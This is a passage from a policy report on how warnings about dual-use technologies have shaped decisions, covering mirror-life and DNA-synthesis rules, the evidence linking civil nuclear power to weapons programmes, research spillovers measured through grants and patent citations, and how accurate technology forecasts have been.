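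The rest of the policy met strong opposition. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology wants the government to pay for safer laboratories instead of prohibiting work that helps to detect and treat disease. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thought the wording was so vague that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. There is some evidence that officials applied an earlier order too strictly. About half of 40 projects that the government suspended under it in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The clause on mirror life disrupts much less useful work, because chemists can make mirror-image drugs without a mirror bacterium.

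### Which warnings changed decisions

| Technology | Warning | What it named | Timing | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (weapons) | Lederberg, 1970 | A field of research | Three years before the Soviet decision | Added to the case for a treaty, which the Soviet Union broke |
| Recombinant DNA (accidents) | Berg and colleagues, 1974 | Particular experiments | Within two years of the first experiments | A pause, then NIH rules in 1976 |
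| DNA synthesis | Church, 2004; federal advisory board, 2006 | The orders to check and who should check them | Before any known attack | Voluntary screening, then a US funding rule in full force from 2027 |
| Virus discovery | Esvelt, 2022 | A type of programme and how others could misuse its results | Before field work began | USAID ended DEEP VZN in 2023, perhaps for other reasons |
| Mirror life | 38 scientists, 2024 | An organism and the research that funders should refuse | Probably ten years or more before anyone could make one | A US funding ban in 2026 |

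Most of these warnings were more specific than the ones about computing, which helped but did not guarantee a quick response. The advisory board's advice on DNA synthesis was very practical, yet the government took almost 20 years to follow it, compared with 19 months to act on mirror life. The difference probably has more to do with how disruptive it was to act than with the quality of the warnings. Screening affects a whole industry and thousands of laboratories, whereas very few people had plans to build a mirror cell.

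This fits Sandberg's finding that technology bans have tended to work when few people want the technology or when one body makes the decision, and to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to hide and in demand. Most countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, for example, and these bans seem to hold because hardly anyone wants to do it. Demand for mirror bacteria is low for now but could rise if a government came to see them as a weapon. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to promise not to develop them, even if it suspects another country of doing so.

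A ban on federal funding does not always stop research. In 1996 Congress stopped federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. Sandberg describes how private funders kept supporting the research, several states funded it to keep scientists from leaving, and it continues around the world. The same could happen with mirror life, since the July policy does not stop private funding.

It will be hard to tell whether the ban is working. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) thinks scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to 30 years, so even a useless ban would look successful for at least a decade. The policy provides one earlier indicator by requiring institutions that receive federal money for biology to report annually any research of the forbidden kinds that they carry out with other funds.

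## Civil nuclear power and weapons across countries

Nuclear power has spread to enough countries for researchers to test statistically whether it is linked to weapons programs. The first reactor to supply an electricity grid started up in the Soviet Union in 1954. Dozens of countries have since built power reactors, and by one widely used count, 17 countries tried to build nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009. Researchers can include the countries where no weapons program followed, which historians tend to overlook when they choose cases one at a time.

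### What power and weapons programmes share

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a civil programme can provide the means to make both. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to no more than about 5 per cent, while weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent. As Moniz wrote in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Radioactive Questions* (2026), the technology that enriches uranium for reactors can also make the fuel for a bomb. Power reactors also produce plutonium as a by-product, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the used fuel. Physicists and engineers trained in a civil programme can move to a military one.

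*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) describes two more political routes. The officials who run a nuclear industry may lobby for weapons to gain money or prestige. A power programme also gives a government an innocent reason to buy enrichment or reprocessing equipment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

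In 1946, eight years before the Soviet reactor started up, an American government report concluded that atomic weapons and peaceful atomic energy depended on "the same industry and same technology". Governments could still decide then whether to share the technology and on what terms. The United States chose to share it through its Atoms for Peace programme, which began in 1953 and helped other countries with civil nuclear technology in return for promises not to use it for weapons.

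### Nuclear aid and weapons programmes

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested whether civil nuclear aid spread weapons. He studied more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received this aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they faced a military threat. The pattern held even for aid that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that all civil nuclear aid carries some risk of spreading weapons.

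Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported a similar pattern in 2014 for technical help from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and also inspects nuclear sites. They found the link in help with the fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling used fuel. The IAEA's aid may therefore add to the risk that its inspectors are there to control.

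Four critics responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), an exchange in which he also took part. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had in his own research blamed proliferation on a much narrower class of help, namely enrichment and reprocessing technology and bomb designs. If Kroenig is right, a government can sell reactors fairly safely as long as it withholds a few sensitive items, whereas on Fuhrmann's view it also has to worry about the students it trains.

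India's nuclear test of May 1974 supports parts of both views. Canada had supplied a research reactor and the United States had supplied heavy water to run it, and India had promised to use the reactor peacefully. India separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel in its own reprocessing plant, which it had justified by its plans for nuclear power, and used the plutonium in an explosion that it described as peaceful. In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned India that Canada would reconsider its help if India used Canadian equipment for such an explosion. By then India already had the reactor, the plant and the trained staff.

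### Counting countries with power reactors

Miller asked a narrower question than Fuhrmann. He left out research reactors and counted a country as having an energy programme only if it had a power reactor working or under construction. By this definition, 28 countries had an energy programme between 1945 and 2009 and never sought nuclear weapons. Of the 17 countries that sought weapons from 1954 onwards, ten had an energy programme at some point during the attempt, but only five had started the energy programme before the attempt began: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of those five, only Argentina had a working power reactor before then, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

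He also calculated how likely a country was to begin a weapons programme in any given year from 1954 to 2000. The numbers of new programmes below are calculated from his percentages and the number of country-years they are based on.

| Definition of an energy programme | Yearly chance with one | Yearly chance without one | New weapons programmes (with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor working | 0.17% | 0.25% | 1 / 14 |
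| Power reactor working or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% | 4 / 11 |

Countries with nuclear energy programmes look slightly less likely than other countries to start a weapons programme if only working reactors count, but more than twice as likely if reactors under construction count too. The difference comes from three weapons programmes that began while a reactor was under construction but before any was working.

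Countries with reactors tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes it easier for them to build a bomb. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for economic or political differences. He did not adjust for nuclear aid or treaty membership, because an energy programme might lead to weapons through either of these, and adjusting for them could hide that effect. In seven of the models, energy programmes were associated with lower odds of seeking weapons, but none of the nine results was statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. Among the models that adjusted for wealth and industry, the one with the highest estimate for energy programmes found that a programme raised the odds by 40 per cent, while a substantial industrial base multiplied them by about seven.

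These results are good evidence against a very strong link but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. With only 15 new weapons programmes in the data, a model could easily fail to detect a doubling of the risk. Miller acknowledges the small numbers, but they are too small to support his conclusion that the overall effect is close to zero.

An energy programme also made little clear difference to whether countries that sought a bomb succeeded. Four of the nine countries with an energy programme acquired a bomb, compared with three of the eight without. North Korea is hard to classify because other countries briefly worked on a power reactor for it in the early 2000s. Counting it as having an energy programme changes the figures to five of ten and two of seven. Jo and Gartzke's dataset lists no weapons programme ever in Australia or Egypt. Dropping those two failures from Miller's original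 list would raise the success rate without an energy programme to three of six.

### A large increase in a small risk

Fuhrmann's and Miller's findings can both be true, though they appear to contradict each other, because nuclear aid can multiply the risk of a weapons programme and still leave it low. Suppose that each year one in 1,000 countries without aid starts a weapons programme, compared with four in 1,000 countries that receive it. Aid would then quadruple the risk, but 996 of every 1,000 recipients would not start a weapons programme that year.

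If the yearly chances stay the same for 20 years, a country's chance of starting a weapons programme is about 2 per cent without aid and nearly 8 per cent with it. Among 50 countries that receive aid, about four would seek weapons, compared with one if none had received it. Aid would therefore account for three of the four programmes, even though it rarely leads to one. A supplier should care about those three, because even one more nuclear-armed country could do enormous harm.

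This explains only part of the disagreement, since Miller doubts that energy programmes raise the risk much. Fuhrmann and Miller also measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller argues that testing whether nuclear knowledge in general helps to spread weapons would be nearly circular, because nobody can build a weapon without it. That is a fair reason to study power reactors separately. But a government deciding whether to train foreign scientists needs to know how much that training adds to the risk, which Miller's study does not measure.

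Campaigners on both sides have cited the research selectively. WISE International, a group opposed to nuclear power, criticises a writer who cited Miller's study as proof that nuclear power makes a country less likely to seek weapons. The criticism is correct, because failing to find a clear increase in risk does not prove a decrease.

### Countries that wanted the bomb first

Statistical studies can also mistake the direction of cause and effect. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors, training and fuel plants. If countries that receive nuclear aid often seek weapons, the desire for weapons may have led to the aid. This reverse causation would make civil nuclear technology look more dangerous than it is.

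In India, Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded the country's nuclear programme, wanted nuclear power but was also interested in keeping a weapons option open. The Canadian reactor provided the plutonium for the 1974 test, but it is much harder to say whether having the reactor tempted India to build a bomb or whether Bhabha had wanted it partly to make one possible.

Miller tried to limit the problem by comparing each country's reactors in one year with its decision about weapons in the next. This removes cases in which a government openly began a weapons programme and then ordered reactors, as France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan did. It does not remove cases in which a government privately wanted weapons for years before making any decision that historians can date. Any reverse causation left in Miller's figures would exaggerate the link, so it cannot explain why he found so little.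 Reverse causation is a stronger objection to Fuhrmann's finding.

Suppliers do not choose their customers at random either. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that governments use nuclear aid to strengthen their allies and to court the enemies of their enemies. Countries with dangerous neighbours may therefore receive more aid and also have more reason to want a bomb. Researchers can adjust for known military threats, but probably not for everything a worried government knows about its neighbours.

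The bias could also run in the opposite direction. If the United States had stopped the most worrying countries from building reactors, the countries that did build them would make reactors look safer than they are. Miller looked for such cases and found that the United States had succeeded only once, in Libya, which already had a weapons programme.

### Scrutiny and sanctions

Miller accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build. He thinks the effect on the spread of weapons is small because the programme also makes a bomb politically harder to build. Foreign governments watch reactors closely, and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions.

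He tested the effect of scrutiny using 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in about 15 per cent of the assessments of countries with an energy programme and about 52 per cent of the others. They overestimated it in 48 and 15 per cent respectively, and were correct in the remaining 37 and 33 per cent. Power reactors therefore seem to have made the analysts more suspicious without making them much more accurate. Suspicion alone may have been enough to bring pressure, as countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which they had an energy programme, compared with 9 per cent of the years in which they did not.

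These comparisons cover only countries that had already decided to seek weapons, so they cannot show how many others gave up the idea because they expected to be caught. The clearest evidence of deterrence comes from individual decisions. At a meeting in 1977, most Taiwanese officials favoured accepting American demands about their nuclear programme, because nuclear plants would soon supply half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme soon afterwards. Fuel was only part of the pressure, because the United States could also threaten to withdraw military support.

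After India's test, decades of restrictions on nuclear trade significantly slowed its development of nuclear power, according to Weiss's *India and the NPT*. The test also led the main exporting countries to set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees common rules for nuclear sales. In 1978 the United States made its exports conditional on inspections at all of a customer's nuclear sites, and the group adopted the same rule in 1992. Governments had failed to agree on anything comparable for airliners before the Second World War. India eventually regained access to nuclear trade and kept its weapons, which must have made the threat of losing that trade less convincing to other countries.

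A government can avoid much of this attention by not building power reactors. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq's chances of building a bomb by the 1990s depended critically on a foreign country selling it a reactor. The analysts focused on the known link between reactors and weapons, and missed that Iraq could enrich uranium without a reactor. Iraq worked on enrichment in secret and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War began in 1991.

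### How much politics can change

France and Taiwan had similar technical opportunities, but only France built nuclear weapons. Politics probably explains more of this difference than engineering does. France chose reactors that could produce both electricity and plutonium for weapons, and used them for both. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions, partly because American nonproliferation policy became much stricter only after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Taiwan started later and depended on American fuel and protection.

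Military alliances are also part of that politics. In The New York Times' *US-Saudi deal prompts fears of a global nuclear arms race*, Fuhrmann calls them the best tool the United States has had for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, because protected countries have less need of their own. Nine countries have the bomb today, not the dozens once forecast, and the Federation of American Scientists credits American policy for the difference. It deserves some of the credit, but many governments may never have wanted the bomb.

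Counting only the weapons built also understates how much civil programmes have contributed to countries' ability to build them. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. If they decided to build a bomb, these countries could do so sooner than they could have otherwise, possibly by several years.

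Political restraints can also weaken while the technology stays the same. By 2017, only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide were American exports, so the United States had less fuel and equipment to withhold. Miller advised it not to insist that every customer renounce enrichment, because customers could turn to Russia instead. The July 2026 nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia appears to leave open the possibility of enrichment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* raises concerns about this departure from earlier American practice. If suppliers compete by relaxing their conditions, civil nuclear power could lead to weapons more often than it did in the years Miller studied.

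## What grant and patent data show about spillovers between fields

People who study research funding, like those who study nuclear aid, can mistake the direction of cause and effect. Agencies give more money to fields that look promising, and those fields and their neighbours might have done well anyway. To avoid this problem, economists have looked for money that reached one field rather than another almost by accident, and measured what followed. Other researchers test whether patents in one field help to predict patents in another, without trying to establish cause.

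### Money that arrived by chance

The way the National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants leaves some funding decisions partly to chance. About 180 committees, each covering one branch of science, score and rank the applications. Separate institutes, most of them devoted to a disease or a part of the body, supply the money. Each institute has to fund applications in order of their rank within their own committee until its budget runs out, so the fifth-best application in a strong group is treated the same as the fifth-best in a weak one. Near the cut-off, success therefore depends partly on which other applications went to the same committee.

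*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used this rule to measure the effects of extra funding. It illustrates the method with ten cancer applications close to the cut-off, five in cell signalling and five in tumour physiology, with the same average score in each field. Each application asks for $2 million, and the institute funds five of them, so each field would expect $5 million if chance decided. Cell signalling gets two grants and tumour physiology gets three, which puts cell signalling $1 million below its expected funding and tumour physiology $1 million above. The full study covered NIH grants from 1980 to 2005 and used the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off. These windfalls did not predict a field's funding in the year before or after, as they probably would have if they reflected growing enthusiasm for the field.

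An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led companies to obtain about 2.7 more patents, though the data are compatible with anything from roughly zero to five. The estimate includes patents on similar subjects that do not cite NIH research, so it allows for cuts companies may make to their own research when the government pays.

Many of the extra patents concerned diseases that the institute was not trying to treat. Azoulay and colleagues estimated that $10 million produced 1.4 more patents for the intended disease and 2.2 for others. They calculated these figures separately, so the two do not add up to the overall estimate of 2.7. They conclude that more than half of the benefit goes to other diseases, but "about half" is safer, because a simpler comparison without the windfalls gives 2.7 patents for the intended disease and 2.3 for others. The share is this large because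 much of the research concerns basic biology. A cancer institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos that also helps people working on tissue regeneration.

The study counted only chemical and medical patents, so it could not detect spillovers into fields such as computing. It shows that spillovers can be slow. Only about a fifth of the grants awarded from 1980 to 1985 had produced research that a patent cited within ten years. The proportion was approaching two-fifths for grants from the early 1990s.

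The US Department of Energy gives grants to small firms, and some states automatically add their own money when a local firm wins one. Two technologies with the same federal funding can therefore receive different totals depending on where the winning firms are. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) uses these differences to estimate spillovers. The states mostly wanted to help young companies in general, and did not choose which technologies to support. Still, this variation in funding is probably less random than the NIH cut-off, since a state that adds to grants may also help its companies in other ways.

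Myers and Lanahan, whose method did not rely on citations, found that for every patent a grant winner produced, other inventors produced three more. About 60 per cent of these spillovers stayed in the United States, and many were in technologies substantially different from the ones the US Department of Energy wanted to support. An earlier version of the method, described in the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, compared the wording of the department's calls for proposals with the summaries of existing patents to work out which kinds of invention each call was meant to encourage.

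In that earlier version, the estimated cost of one more American patent was about $2.3 million if only close matches to the call counted, and $0.3 million if loosely related patents counted too. Getting some invention out of a research programme is much cheaper than getting the intended one. In the same analysis, inventors in states without a grant winner tended to do less work on the technologies the grants supported. Money for one firm can therefore discourage its rivals, and an estimate based only on areas near the winners would exaggerate the total effect.

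Defence research is closer to the cases in aviation and computing. Governments change their defence budgets mainly for political and military reasons, and many raised them after the attacks of September 2001. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) studied industries across OECD countries and individual firms in France. They used changes in the national total of defence research money to predict how much each industry would receive, and estimated the effect of government funding from those predicted changes alone. The predicted changes are close to random if the industries that usually get the most defence money were not about to grow faster for some other reason. That assumption is plausible but hard to check.

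A working paper by Moretti and the same colleagues reports that when a government increased its research funding for an industry by 10 per cent, private companies in that industry increased their own by 5 to 6 per cent. ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, cites a figure of 4.3 per cent for defence research from an earlier draft. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, so a government that funds military research may stimulate research by companies in rival countries. The study compared spending within each industry, so it does not measure how much other industries benefited. Its estimates also exclude purchases, such as the orders that made chips cheap in the 1960s.

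The medical and energy results agree with Clancy's broader reading of the evidence in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, which is that unintended beneficiaries often gain more from research than the intended ones do. A funder should therefore expect large effects outside its target to be common.

### Predicting patents from citations

Patents usually cite earlier patents on related inventions. To build a citation network, researchers sort patents into fields and count how often the patents in each field cite those in every other field. If drone patents often cite battery patents, researchers infer that knowledge flows from batteries to drones. The flow can be stronger in one direction. For example, patents on computer peripherals draw more on computer communications than communications patents draw on peripherals, according to VoxEU's *Innovation network*.

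Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, tested whether such a network could predict later patenting. They used 1.8 million American patents and based the network only on citations from before 1995. For each pair of fields, they calculated how many citations a patent in one field typically received from the other in each of the ten years after its invention. They then multiplied these rates by the number of recent patents:

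The expected number of patents in field *j* in year *t* is a sum over every other field *k* and every age *a* from 1 to 10 years. Each term multiplies the number of patents in *k* in year *t* − *a* by the number of citations from *j* to *k* at age *a* per patent in *k*.

The main version excludes a field's citations to itself, although they are the majority. A field that is growing for any reason tends to keep growing, so including these citations would make it hard to tell what neighbouring fields contributed.

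An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a government wants to fund battery research to improve electric cars, but worries that it will also help people build armed drones. Over the past decade, inventors obtained 1,000 battery patents, 500 motor patents and 150 drone patents. Each drone patent made a third of its citations to battery patents and two-thirds to motor patents. Acemoglu and colleagues gave each citing patent the same weight regardless of how many citations it made, so batteries get credit for 50 drone patents and motors for 100. That is 0.05 drone patents per battery patent (50 ÷ 1,000) and 0.20 per motor patent (100 ÷ 500). For simplicity, the example treats the whole decade as one period.

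| Next decade | Battery patents | Motor patents | Expected drone patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 500 | (0.05 × 1,000) + (0.20 × 500) = 150 |
| Battery patents double | 2,000 | 500 | (0.05 × 2,000) + (0.20 × 500) = 200 |
| Motor patents double | 1,000 | 1,000 | (0.05 × 1,000) + (0.20 × 1,000) = 250 |

In this example, doubling battery patents raises the expected number of drone patents by a third, and doubling motor patents raises it by two-thirds. If government support would double patents in either field, supporting motors would do more for drones than supporting batteries. Better batteries might also help drones indirectly by encouraging more work on motors, but the example leaves this effect out.

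Patenting in real fields responded less than the formula predicts. When Acemoglu and colleagues divided patents into 36 broad fields, a 10 per cent rise in expected patents was associated with a rise of about 8 per cent in actual patents. With 353 narrower fields, the rise was only 3 to 4 per cent. For the battery subsidy, the broad-field estimate would mean about 28 per cent more drone patents, and the narrow-field estimates only 9 to 12 per cent more. It is not obvious which estimate a funder should use.

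Across the 36 fields, expected patents explained 55 per cent of the variation in actual patents from 1995 to 2004, partly because big fields tend to stay big. The figure fell to 14 per cent after Acemoglu and colleagues allowed for each field's usual size and for national trends. The pattern also depended on keeping at least some computing and communications fields in the data, so the boom in those industries may account for part of it.

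The network changed slowly, with a correlation above 0.9 between one decade and the next, so a map based on old citations stays roughly accurate for years. Influence was also concentrated. The ten classes that contributed most to a field helped to predict its patenting, and the effect faded beyond them. Kerr (2016) adds in *Innovation network*, a summary of the same research, that advances rarely have much effect on very distant fields. Agriculture fits this pattern. In *The Roots of Agricultural Innovation*, Clancy, Heisey and colleagues traced ideas through citations and the wording of patents. They found that more than half of the knowledge behind agricultural inventions came from outside agriculture, but mostly from fields close to it.

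### Predicting how fast a field will grow

Changes in patenting are harder to predict than which fields will be large. In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) tried to predict these changes using almost ten million American patents in about 650 fields. They found that a field tended to grow faster when the fields it cited were growing fast. The relationship disappeared when they redirected the citations at random as a check.

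In their model, a field's growth depends on its own research effort and on the growth of the fields it learns from. Their example has two technologies that each draw half of their knowledge from the other. Research effort grows by 2 per cent a year in the first and 5 per cent in the second, and in the long run knowledge grows by 2.75 and 4.25 per cent a year. If a funder raises the growth of effort in the first technology to 4 per cent, the model's equations give long-run rates of 4.25 and 4.75 per cent. The second technology's growth rate rises by half a percentage point with no change in its own research effort, while the first's rises by three times as much.

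When the model used actual patent data, a field nearly always gained more from extra effort of its own than from the same increase in any other single field. Pichler and colleagues found only five exceptions in one version of the model, including multipurpose hand tools, which relied heavily on patents for medical diagnosis and surgery. A funder that avoids paying for a risky technology directly will therefore usually advance it less, but still somewhat.

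To test the model, Pichler and colleagues fitted it to data up to 2002 and predicted the number of patents in each field for every year from 2003 to 2017. Compared with a standard method that used only each field's own past, using the network reduced the average error by about 20 percentage points, for example from 60 per cent to 40 per cent. When they also gave the model the actual growth of neighbouring fields, which a real forecaster would not know, the reduction was 28 points.

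The average result does not hold for every field. When the forecasts used no future data on neighbouring fields, the network clearly improved them for 41 per cent of fields and clearly worsened them for 18 per cent. The test also used some information that was unavailable in 2002, because it sorted old patents into the latest set of categories.

Patent texts can reveal links that citations miss. Azoulay and colleagues point out that patent examiners add many patent citations, so a citation may not mean that the inventor learned anything from the earlier work. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) uses the wording of patents to connect fields, and treats the inventiveness of a field's neighbours and the strength of its connections to them as separate influences. The distinction matters because a grant might make batteries better, or it might pay battery and drone engineers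 to work together, and a count of battery patents would capture only the first effect.

### What patent counts leave out

Patents are a poor record of secret work and crime. Soviet weapons biologists hid their work, and criminals do not patent ransomware. A citation network could have shown that genetic engineering and encryption were growing, but not that either was helping people build weapons or extort money.

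Another limitation is that Pichler and colleagues used a fixed list of fields. They acknowledge that this leaves out breakthrough technologies, which have no past citations to learn from. This probably matters most for public funders because, according to Dyevre (2024), patents from government-funded research open up new technological fields more often than other patents do.

Patent counts also don't measure danger, since a bomb fuse and a garden hose each count as one patent. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) argue in *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs* that evaluations of American grants to small firms should examine what gets invented as well as who invents it. That would help, but someone would still have to judge which inventions could do harm.

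More patents also don't translate directly into a technology arriving sooner. If drone technology advanced in step with the number of drone patents, the battery subsidy in the example would make a decade's progress arrive about one to two years earlier. But a single patent on navigation might matter more than 50 on propellers, in which case the patent count would be a bad guide to timing.

For a funder worried about one particular link, the most serious limitation of these results is that they are averages. Azoulay and colleagues studied about 153,000 grants. If one of those grants had produced a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, the average number of patents per $10 million would not have visibly changed, yet that grant could have mattered more than all the others combined. A funder could use a citation network to narrow the search, by listing the ten or so fields that build most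 heavily on the one it plans to support and asking specialists in each what someone might do with the results.

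## How well links between technologies have been forecast

A citation network can show which fields are likely to gain from a grant, but most people who warned about airliners, encryption or genetic engineering relied on their own judgement. Researchers who have checked how often such judgements are right have nearly always scored forecasts about one technology at a time, so their results apply only indirectly to links between technologies.

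### How often technology forecasts come true

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a study for the US Department of Defense, tested which kinds of forecast had been most accurate. It used 310 forecasts with verifiable outcomes, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Each forecast named a year, and it counted as a success if the error was no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Just under 40 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of longer ones.

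Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later wanted to know how far to trust long-term forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), written for it by one of the same researchers, applied this rule to 435 forecasts of ten years or more from documents published between 1964 and 2000. The success rate was between 33 and 36 per cent at every length, and 37 per cent for forecasts about technology. Accuracy may therefore fall less steeply with time than the earlier study suggested. But the rule permits larger errors in longer forecasts, so a 25-year forecast could be seven and a half years out in either direction and still count as correct. That is too loose for a funder who needs to know whether a defence will arrive before a weapon.

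*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported much better results, partly because it used an easier test. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts of military technology for the year 2020, all published between 1991 and 2000, from sources that included an Army study and a thriller. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology already existed anywhere in the world, whether fully tested, on sale or in experimental use. The average score, which allowed for partial credit, was 0.76 out of 1. A technology that had arrived 15 years early still earned full marks, whereas Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a miss.

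Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats and left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A bigger weakness, which they acknowledge, is that they did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted. A funder worried about side effects has most to fear from those technologies.

Forecasts about information technology did best. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for sensing, communications and cyber warfare, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar gap among 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright explains the gap by noting that computers were already getting steadily cheaper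 and more capable in 1967. Such a trend helps to predict how fast future chips will be, but is little help in predicting how people will use them.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) doubts that anyone can learn much from these scores. He had commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy and found its results hard to interpret. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, experts predicted "a central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which is true or false depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or millions. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and few expected anyone to check their predictions.

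The lack of a baseline is probably the most serious problem, because a forecaster can get a high score by making only easy predictions. In 1980 American officials forecast a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, which was about 3 per cent too high, but extending the growth rate of the time would also have come within 10 per cent. Fye and colleagues and Mullins compared forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser found neither comparison convincing.

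It is also hard to tell which methods work. In Mullins's sample, forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time and forecasts by experts 16 per cent. However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. That report predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, though they had used one, the bazooka, since 1942. The low figure may reflect one weak report more than a general failing of experts.

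Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. A funder can use forecasts of whether a link will appear to decide which links to worry about, but needs forecasts of timing to estimate whether a defence will keep its lead. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best AI forecasters statistically tied with ten professionals, but the questions came from a period of only four months, so the result is a poor guide to forecasting links that take a decade to appear.

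### Tracing technologies back to research

Another way to study links is to start with a finished technology and look for the research behind it. In 1965 the Pentagon set up teams to do this for 20 weapons and other military systems, including missiles, torpedoes and a cargo aircraft. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports the results. Each team compared a system with its predecessor, identified the new ideas that explained the improvement, and traced them back to the people who first tested them.

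The teams documented 710 of these research events. Only a handful were basic research done purely to extend knowledge. Over 85 per cent of the technological events took place after a group working on an application had defined the problem. *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's summary in *Science*, reports that only 10 per cent of the innovations that improved the newer systems existed when engineers designed the older ones.

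The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), a study of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, matrix isolation (a chemical technique) and magnetic ferrites, which early computers used for memory. About 70 per cent of the events that led to them were research with no practical goal. This research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The events leading to ferrites began with crystal chemistry in 1895.

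The two studies disagreed mainly because they covered different periods. The Pentagon's teams counted only work done after the Second World War, while the NSF's researchers went back as far as the 1850s. The Pentagon's teams found that some basic research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, so their starting date excluded much of it. They usually had about three months to study each system, and they also counted only what was new since the previous one, which left out any science that both used.

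Each agency had an interest in the answer, and each agency's study supported its own spending. Both studies also gave every event equal weight, so the invention of the transistor counted the same as a minor component. If the Pentagon's study had looked further back, it would have found a larger share of basic research, but that would not have shown that new basic research was as useful as the old.

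The studies disagree, but they suggest roughly when people can foresee a link. Nobody studying crystals in 1895 could have predicted computer memory. But research aimed at a particular problem reached a weapon in about nine years, and the people doing it usually knew what the problem was. It is therefore reasonable to expect funders of applied research to ask where it might lead next. Funders of basic research who ask the same question will often get no useful answer.

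Even late forecasts went wrong. Before work began on the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo aircraft, planners were wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge already existed. About 41 per cent of the research events behind Lance took place after development had started, as did 60 per cent of those behind the Minuteman II. Some important scientific ideas also came from people who were not recognised experts, often after other specialists had rejected the approach. A panel of leading scientists might therefore miss a link because its members do not expect the research to succeed.

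### Bottlenecks and missing inventions

Engineers can sometimes tell what others will work on next, because a complicated machine has an obvious weak point. *The Direction of Technological Change*, by the economist Nathan Rosenberg (1969), gives many examples. In 1900 a new kind of steel allowed cutting tools to work at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a limit of about 20 for heavy cuts. Existing machines could not stand the strain or run fast enough, so manufacturers had to redesign most of the machines' other parts.

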